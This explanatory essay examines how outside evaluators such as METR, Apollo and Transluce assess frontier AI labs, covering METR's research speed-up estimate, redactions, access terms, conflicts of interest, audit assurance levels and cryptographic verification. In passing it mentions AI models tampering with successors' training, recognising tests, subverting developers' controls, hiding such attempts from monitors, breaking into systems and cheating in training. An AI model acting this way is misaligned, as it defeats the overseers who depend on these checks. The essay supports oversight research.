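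Readers can sometimes notice this kind of wording without seeing the private version by comparing what a lab has said about the same quantity at different times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's publications. If "at least 1.5" and "less than two" refer to the same quantity, both are true of 1.97, but neither would lead a reader to guess it. When a lab gives only an upper or lower limit, it makes sense to ask for its best estimate.

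### Measuring Anthropic's research speed

METR's assessment of research speed came out on the same day as its review and drew on much more than the risk report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

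The team worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa reports that it didn't ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR got better access than it had expected. The team learned when each unreleased model had become available to most employees, which let it place these models on the same timeline as public ones.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or to 3. The public evidence is mostly about AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

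| Basis for the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The interval in the top row understates the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes mainly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. These assumptions matter because a point on a capability index isn't a fixed unit like a metre. If the tasks near the top of the scale are further apart in difficulty than the index assumes, a model that has moved past them has made more progress than its score shows. METR thought most of the alternative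 assumptions fit the data about equally well, so readers have little reason to prefer 1.9 to the other estimates.

The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. To use invented point values, if the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and Anthropic's normal rate was about 13.5 points a year, the same 19 points would give a ratio of only 1.4. METR considered whether a slow period before late 2025 made the later rise look larger.

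METR gave two possible explanations for getting only 1.4 when it included every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, and then the figure for Anthropic alone might be the better guide. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

News reports tended to drop these details. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That is fair as a short summary, but it leaves out that METR's finding was about tasks with clear goals and gradable answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complex real-world work.

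### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and called this guess substantially uncertain. If research went from a speed of 1 to a speed of 2, an 80% share would mean that AI added 0.8 and other things added 0.2. But the final speed is uncertain too, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by either 1.3 or 3. With the same 80% share, AI would have added about 0.24 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

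The 80% and the 1.9 also apply to different periods. The 1.9 describes the whole period since October 2025, while METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. So it would be a mistake to multiply the two figures and conclude that AI had been adding that much all year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. Other causes were harder to rule out, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now tried far more. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls very little weight. Even if the figure is right, a researcher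 who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same computers to run them.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation that uses only public data. In 2024 OpenAI began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and its scores on Epoch's index started to rise about twice as fast. The rate for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough at the time. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. On this account, each company's rate has doubled once, so the industry as a whole hasn't sped up twice.

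Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public data quite well. METR's strongest public reply is that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in Anthropic's rate look more likely than a one-time jump. That doesn't fully answer the explanation, which also predicts a lasting change, since OpenAI's faster rate continued after 2024. Evidence about what improved inside Anthropic's training could help decide between them. METR saw such evidence, including measures of reinforcement learning and estimates of progress in algorithms, but readers can't see most of it.

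### When the main evidence is redacted

METR published a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe, including important intermediate measurements, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds as the company did.

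A reader should look for this kind of statement before reading the findings, because it varies a lot between METR's publications. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, although it could have blocked publication. That sounds better than the assessment of research speed, but heavy redaction can result from an evaluator having seen a great deal, and these reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal report. They could judge its reasoning but had little basis for judging whether its facts were right.

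The redactions don't affect all of METR's conclusions equally. Readers hardly need the hidden evidence to believe that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before late 2025. METR published the benchmark analysis, and nostalgebraist can see the change in the ordinary index without any internal models. Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is a modest change. METR's overall judgement of about two is close to the result of the public analysis alone.

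To judge the 80% figure, outsiders have only the interviews METR was able to describe, a few loose polls, and a plausible rival explanation. Someone who trusts METR's judgement should still move towards thinking that AI is the main cause, since METR saw the most relevant evidence and had no obvious wish to reach that answer. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. But it would be unwise to use 80% in a forecast as if it were a measurement.

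Readers have to rely even more on METR's judgment about what happens next. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the coming year, which is perhaps the most important finding in the assessment for a government deciding how quickly to act. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so an outside economist who suspects that a shortage of computing power will slow research down can't check whether METR considered that argument properly, or which measurements it used to reject it.

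Redaction also prevents anyone from correcting METR the way METR corrected Anthropic. METR could report the missing survey answer because it knew how Anthropic had counted the responses, and it got Anthropic to look again at the training pressure because it could ask follow-up questions. METR's researchers are careful, but they make mistakes too, and if they misread a redacted chart, the error could go unnoticed for years. Even a reader who is certain that METR is honest therefore has reason to be less confident in the conclusion.

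Anthropic's redactions didn't extend to METR's highest-level conclusions, so they couldn't turn a worrying verdict into a reassuring one. METR could also say whether a finding depended on redacted material. A reader who trusts METR can therefore rule out that it privately believed the opposite of what it published. But these terms don't protect the reader when METR never received the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion by then, so it could publish only the fact that the check didn't happen.

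Evaluators could make verdicts like this one easier to use by publishing two estimates, one based only on public evidence and the other on all the evidence. If METR had put AI's share at 50% from the public evidence and 80% from all of it (the 50% is invented), readers would know how much they were taking on trust. The difference would show roughly how strongly the hidden evidence favored a higher share, but would reveal very little about how Anthropic trains its models.

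## Judging the outside evaluators who see private evidence

When a lab redacts most of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research speed, readers mostly have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. Evaluators now often publish the terms they worked under, so readers can check those even though they can't check the judgement directly. An evaluator who spent months with a lab's internal records deserves more trust than an equally honest one who read a single report by the lab.

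Seven questions are worth asking about any outside review:

1. What could the evaluator see, and what did the lab keep from it?
2. Who chose what it would investigate?
3. Who paid for the work?
4. What personal and professional ties do its staff have to the lab?
5. Who could block, cut or delay its report?
6. Could it tell readers about the cuts?
7. Who can end its access?

### How the terms have changed

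Labs used to have more control over what outside testers published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from the company's contracts with testers. These required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing and treated anything an unreleased model wrote as confidential. One excerpt also made the contract's terms confidential, so testers who signed that contract couldn't freely tell readers what they had agreed to.

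In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier lab give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the accord as including a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A promise to partner with an evaluator doesn't specify what the evaluator can see or publish, so very different arrangements could satisfy it.

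Anthropic brought in six METR staff in October. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes the terms in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own conditions, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms for the other three in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

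| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Company's power over the report | Other important terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto it or cut any part, but cut nothing | METR disclosed the veto |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | No veto; can require cuts within agreed categories | Anthropic decides what fits a category; METR can say what access it really got |
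| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Can ask for cuts to confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Can cut confidential information and ask for delays | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
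| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | Can ask for cuts to non-public information | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Can cut confidential information and ask for delays | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Frontier Risk Report (four companies) | Each company's most capable internal models, and private information about their use | No veto; could cut or anonymise its own information | A company could leave without anyone announcing it |

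A lab's announcement doesn't always describe the terms behind a particular report, so readers should go by the terms stated in the report itself. METR published its October review five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, but Jurkovic and colleagues had started the review under the old one, so Anthropic still had a veto. METR published its assessment of research speed two weeks after that, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a much wider power than cutting a few agreed categories.

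### What an evaluator can see

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the lab's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on factors that a test of the model can't show, for example whether the company monitors every copy and how staff respond to alerts. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo concluded in September that evaluators need the same access as employees.

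Two months later Apollo accepted considerably less access from OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce says outright that its own six weeks are not comparable to employee-like access.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of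 the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The lack of Slack access matters because an evaluator could use Slack to find out what to ask about. A lab that picks the documents and the interviewees will tend to show what it already thinks is relevant, even if it is trying to help. An evaluator who can search old messages might find an engineer complaining that a monitoring system kept crashing, a problem nobody had thought to mention.

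Restrictions on interviews have a similar effect. OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee who thinks a manager is hiding a problem is unlikely to approach Apollo if OpenAI will hear about it first.

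Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI ran the pilot voluntarily, with credible partners, but should also recognize that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its pledge under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but didn't mention Altman's much stronger commitment. Mowshowitz reads the omission as a sign that OpenAI is backing away from that commitment. The pilot could still be a first step, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

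Anthropic's arrangement goes further, with some exclusions. METR's team doesn't get customer data or material covered by legal privilege, and normally doesn't get details of model architecture. Anthropic reasons that these details could leak because evaluators also work with its competitors, and that architecture rarely matters for judging risk. If it does matter, staff can share it with explicit internal approval. The policy seems reasonable, though it leaves Anthropic to judge what is relevant.

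It also helps to know what an evaluator asked for and didn't get. Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish each request, the answer, and how any refusal affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused a request for routine monitoring logs, for example, readers would learn something about the logs or about OpenAI without seeing the logs.

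### Vetoes, cuts and what an evaluator can say about them

If a lab can veto publication, favourable reviews are less informative, even when the evaluators are honest. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews of a lab, six favourable and four unfavourable, and the lab blocks three of the unfavourable ones. The public sees six favourable reviews and one unfavourable one, so the share of favourable reviews appears to be 86% when it is really 60%. Readers couldn't detect this from the published reviews, even though each one is accurate.

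Anthropic didn't use its veto on the October review, although the reviewers gave its safeguards little credit and wrote that the risk was low mainly because the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but it would count for more if evaluators could also say when a lab had blocked a review.

The Frontier Risk Report gave companies no veto, but it let them leave silently, which could filter the results in much the same way. Any company could withdraw for any reason before approving the use of its private information, and readers wouldn't know it had taken part. The option to leave also gives some leverage to companies that stay. METR offered this option to get companies to join a voluntary pilot, and disclosed it in the report.

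METR mentioned redactions in that report only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that the report omits, without a note, a number of details supporting its main claims. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore useful evidence about the industry as a whole, but ranking the four labs by how much criticism each received would misuse it.

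Meta-transparency is an evaluator's right to say publicly what it was not allowed to see or publish. It keeps readers from mistaking a partial report for a complete one, though the evidence is still missing. Apollo considers this right essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Anthropic sorts its arrangements with outside evaluators into three levels, which differ in what the evaluator can see and publish. At the lowest level, the evaluator gets only the information Anthropic thinks a narrow investigation needs, and it needs the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, it gets more information and doesn't need approval. Anthropic can still require certain kinds of cuts, but the evaluator can publish its opinion of whether they were justified. At the top level, the evaluator has the same publication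 rights and access similar to an employee's. Only METR is at the top level so far, so a reader who hears that "independent evaluators" have reviewed an Anthropic model should ask which ones.

Some restrictions are harder to work around. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it doesn't have those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule sensibly guards against publishing employees' mistakes and gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which true statements become public.

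Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only for released models. If it found that the internal model deceived people ten times as often as the released ones, it couldn't include that in its public report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. For everyone else, a reassuring public report is evidence only about the released models, and the lack of published results for the internal model is not evidence either way about how it behaves.

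Evaluators also have to be willing to use their right to complain about redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged in its assessment of Anthropic's research speed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Is METR independent enough?

Four days after Altman made his promise, the blogger SE Gyges attacked the whole idea of relying on METR, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and too easy to remove.

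METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it works from a research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and doubts that METR could meet that standard. Bot Mutiny later reported that one member of the team assessing Anthropic's research speed had talked to Anthropic about a job and received an offer. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

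Disclosing a tie helps readers, but it doesn't remove the tie. The field is small, and most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked at a lab, have friends at one, or could get a job there, so strict rules would exclude many of the best evaluators. A cooling-off period, during which someone who leaves an evaluator can't join a lab it has assessed, would deal with some of the problem while excluding fewer of them. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments has a section on cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. This seems like a good idea, and METR could do it without any lab's permission.

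Gyges objects that METR accepts free tokens from labs, though it refuses payment. Tokens are what labs sell, and METR's are worth a lot, since thieves were able to steal about $600,000 of its free credit. But an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and it would be odd to insist that METR pay Anthropic for that. Free tokens are a bigger concern when they support an evaluator's other work. METR states that it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would hurt METR.

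The other part concerns donors. Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. Even if it wasn't, a reader could reasonably worry about an evaluator whose supporters own part of the company it evaluates. The connection is indirect, though, and a donor who invested in Anthropic may also care a great deal about AI safety.

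Other evaluators have more direct financial ties. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and 春夏冬 reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither kind of funding exists yet. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down, which suggests it values its independence. METR's refusal to take cash looks fairly strict by comparison.

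Gyges also argues that METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six people can't watch everything Anthropic does, but they can learn a lot from a sample. If one in every 100 transcripts from a training run shows a model cheating, someone who reads 300 transcripts chosen at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This calculation no longer applies if the lab chooses the 300, so control over the sample can matter more than the number of staff. A random sample will usually miss much rarer behaviour, so the evaluator also needs good search tools or some idea of where to look.

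The strongest of these objections may be that labs can revoke access, though Gyges calls it the least of them. Anthropic can't veto METR's report, but it can decline to invite METR back, and METR's whole approach depends on labs letting it in. The Frontier Risk Report openly describes the effects. The need for good relationships shaped METR's decision to offer a silent exit. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and none of these choices means that a conclusion was wrong, but each choice favoured the companies.

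METR's published work is the best evidence on the other side. In May, METR (2026) publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research, including the miscounted survey answer. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic would have been unlikely to volunteer that criticism. The October reviewers went further and recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information it had redacted from its report.

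METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in each of these reviews, as it did in its review of the 2025 sabotage report. Readers can't learn much about METR's independence from this, because an honest evaluator and a timid one would both agree if the risk really was low. Readers would learn more from seeing what METR does when a lab calls a risk low and METR thinks it is high. Until that happens, readers can reasonably trust METR's specific criticisms more than its reassurance, since METR has something to lose by criticizing a lab.

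### When moderate access is enough

Employee-like access is expensive and makes leaks more likely, so it matters how much an evaluator can learn without it. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR read the unredacted text and asked the company questions. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, thought that this kind of review, together with a detailed and thoughtful risk report, could probably give a reasonably accurate picture of the risk, as long as companies and their employees don't brazenly lie.

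That assumption is more plausible than it may sound. A company can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing what to mention. Giving a false written answer to a precise question is riskier, because many employees may know the truth and any of them could reveal it. A good reviewer can therefore learn a lot by asking for precise answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, did this when it reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, then asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic answered all of them.

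Greenblatt was less sure that this would work once the risk was large, because companies would then be under more pressure. Greenblatt also saw a biased choice of reviewer as a particularly serious threat. METR said at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

Moderate access can also fail when the company is honest, because a company can only answer questions about what it knows. If METR had asked Anthropic in June 2026 whether its models had broken into anyone's systems during testing, Anthropic could have said in good faith that it knew of no such case. The evidence was in transcripts that nobody had checked for break-ins, and an evaluator with access to them might have found it.

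How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. The unredacted report is enough to judge whether an argument makes sense. To check a figure, the evaluator needs the data behind it and someone who can explain how the lab collected that data. Checking a claim that something has never happened requires the most access, because the evaluator has to be able to look where the lab hasn't.

### Bank examiners and accountants

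Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. Banks understand their own risks better than outsiders do, so regulators station examiners inside the largest ones to notice dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. METR's staff resemble these examiners in that they work inside the company, handle secrets its competitors would like to have, and also examine those competitors.

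Gyges is right that METR can see inside the company as a bank examiner would, but lacks an examiner's authority. Bank examiners, Gyges points out, work for the government, which can punish a bank that breaks the rules. A bank also can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings. But Gyges goes well beyond the evidence in calling the comparison a malicious lie meant to sabotage regulation. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic stated openly that the arrangement is voluntary and set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

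Publication matters much more for METR than for bank examiners. Examiners usually keep their findings confidential, and the system can still work because the regulator can order the bank to change. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything and can only tell other people what it found, so each redaction reduces its already limited power.

Financial auditors are perhaps a closer match, since they are private organisations normally paid by the companies they audit. Investors still find audits useful, partly because auditors must follow common standards and answer to a regulator. The US created such a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in 2002, after formally independent audits had failed to prevent accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

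*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It also proposes standard contract terms, so that a lab can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and auditors in either direction. It calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's many authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, whose organisations would probably get more work if labs had to undergo audits. That is a reason to scrutinise the proposal, but these authors also know better than most people where current arrangements fail.

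Financial auditors also have detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, which they check accounts against. Nobody has written equivalent rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to train or use, and a new regulator couldn't quickly provide them.

### Checking claims or producing evidence

That gap is behind a disagreement about what evaluators should be doing. One approach starts from the lab's claims and tests whether they are true. Brundage and colleagues define auditing largely in these terms, as rigorous verification of developers' safety and security claims and an evaluation of their practices against relevant standards. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows a similar plan. It will assess four claims:

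- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' controls.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

When an evaluation starts from claims the lab has already made, the lab can't easily redefine success afterwards, and readers can see which claims held up. The claim about internal use is a good one to test because one clear case in OpenAI's records would refute it. Confirming it is much harder, since the records might be incomplete and a capable model might have hidden its attempt.

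Cotra thinks this approach is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. The claim about training, for example, is hard to verify because almost any training that rewards a model for finishing tasks might slightly encourage it to get around obstacles, including its developers' controls. Two careful evaluators could read the same training records and disagree about whether this counts as encouraging subversion.

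Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate important questions as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and looking for creative ways to test them. They would then aim for evidence transparency, publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outside scientists could form their own views and help work out what the standards should be. An evaluator who checks only the lab's claims may also miss a danger that the lab never mentioned.

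Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which answers some of Gyges's worries better than rules about friendships could. Outsiders can't tell from a verdict alone whether an evaluator did careful work or went easy on the lab. Other researchers can spot weak work if the evaluator also publishes its methods and data, so a lab gains less by choosing a friendly evaluator. METR's statistical analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores would be fairly easy to criticise on its methods and data, whoever METR's staff are friends with.

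But labs won't let everything be published, and the most important evidence is often the most sensitive. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make perfect evidence transparency impossible. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't create justified trust in frontier labs, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They think the public will always need someone to examine the confidential evidence and report their conclusions.

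The two approaches can work together, and probably should. In its announcement, Apollo turns OpenAI's claims into open questions, such as whether training encourages subversion, and it plans to publish its methods and limitations along with its conclusions. The disagreement matters more when time is short. An official who has to decide this month whether to rely on a lab's safeguards needs a clear verdict on a specific claim, while one writing rules for the next five years would get more from published evidence about how the safeguards fail.

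### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly examine a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety.

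Level 1 is the best current practice as of January 2026. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and recommends that the most advanced labs reach level 2 soon. Level 2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, partly because they depend on technical tools that don't exist in a usable form, such as secure hardware that can prove what a computer ran.

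So no current evaluator can promise that a lab hasn't deceived it. Greenblatt's condition that companies don't brazenly lie also applies to METR's embedded team, although that team is more likely to notice a lie. A reader who thinks a lab would fabricate internal data should give little weight to any of the arrangements in the table. Most readers probably worry more about selective disclosure and honest mistakes, and deeper access helps a lot with those.

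METR's team at Anthropic seems to be moving towards level 2. It has wide access and can study the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's pilots look closer to level 1, since each covers a limited set of models, records or questions. These placements are rough, because the levels describe individual audits and a narrow audit can still be excellent. METR's study of a single training run at OpenAI might produce better evidence about that run than a broad review of the company would.

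The paper lists many things auditors may need, including access to the internal workings of models, training processes, records of how the company makes decisions, interviews with staff, and the division of computing power between different uses. Anthropic dropped the check on computing power from METR's assessment halfway through. The paper recommends matching access to the scope of the audit and the confidence it is meant to provide, so not every audit would need everything on the list. For information too sensitive to hand over, it suggests letting a few auditors see it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system analyse it and report only the result.

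Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. METR's October review agreed with a claim about Anthropic's risk as of 15 July. By the time anyone outside could read it, that claim was more than three months old, and Anthropic's staff might already have been using something more capable.

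## Proving a result without revealing the model

However much access an evaluator gets, readers still have to trust the evaluator. Three tools from cryptography and computer security can replace some of that trust with evidence anyone can check. A cryptographic commitment fixes a file's contents now and lets its owner reveal them later. A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that signs a statement of what it ran. These tools can establish which model took a test and what it scored.

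### Cryptographic commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces a code of 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, but if someone changes a single comma, the new code looks nothing like the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to make two files that share a code. The fastest known method for making two such files needs about 2^128 attempts, which would take a billion computers, each making a trillion attempts a second, around ten billion years.

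A lab commits to a file by publishing a code computed from it. To open the commitment, the lab publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the code and compare. If the file is easy to guess, the lab has to add a long random number to it before computing the code. Otherwise, a reader who knew that the file held only a whole-number score from 0 to 100 could compute the codes for all 101 possibilities and see which matched.

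Commitments are well suited to reports of unfixed software flaws. Anthropic couldn't describe most of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, because they were still unfixed. In such cases, a lab can publish a code for each flaw report immediately, and the report once users have installed a fix. Readers would then know that the lab already had the report on the day of the announcement. They would still need the software's maintainers to say whether the flaw was real and serious, and the report's code can't show whether a model or a person found the flaw.

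Readers should also count the commitments a lab has not opened. If a lab publishes 1,000 codes and has opened 100 of them two years later, the other 900 could be unfixed flaws or false alarms that the lab doesn't want to disclose. A lab can also commit to ten contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true. It helps if the lab lists all its commitments in one public log, with a date by which it will open each one or explain why it can't.

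### Committing before a test

Commitments can also make selective reporting much harder. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If a lab runs *k* independent tests, the chance that the model fails all of them is 0.95^*k*, so the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95^*k*.

| Tests run | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
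| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that the model is safe, and a safe model passes each test 95% of the time. If the lab ran one test and the model passed, the reader's confidence should rise to 95%. If the lab ran 20 tests and would have published any pass, the announcement could look exactly the same, but the reader's confidence should rise only to about 61%. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one of the 20, but a dangerous one also has a 64% chance of doing so.

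Repeated runs of one test aren't fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a question once will probably misunderstand it again. The chance of a false success in 20 runs would then usually be between 5% and 64%.

A lab can address selective reporting by committing, before testing, to a plan that names the model, the questions, the pass mark and the number of runs. When it reveals the plan afterwards, readers can see whether it meant to run one test or 20. If it ran 20 and the model passed one, a dangerous model with a 5% chance of passing each test would do as well on average.

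Even if a lab has to commit to a test plan in advance, it could first run 20 tests in private and then commit to the one it passed. Meta tried 27 versions of its model on LMArena before launching Llama 4, and a commitment on launch day would not have revealed the other 26. To keep a lab from practicing on the test, someone outside the lab has to write questions that the lab hasn't seen.

The evaluator doesn't want to give the lab its test questions, since the lab could train on them, and the lab doesn't want to give the evaluator its model's weights. Sealed hardware lets them run the test while keeping both private.

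### How sealed hardware works

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer that the computer's owner can't look inside. The chip encrypts the memory this area uses, so the operating system and the company running the data centre can read only scrambled data. The chip also computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. This signed statement is called an attestation.

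*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the reader of a signed statement. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificates. The hash must match a program the reader has already approved. The statement must also include a fresh random number that the reader supplied, which stops someone from reusing an old statement.

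The second check takes the most work, because a hash doesn't show what the program does. Somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it, and confirm that the result has the same hash. If the program is public, many people can do this independently.

### A secret test of a secret model

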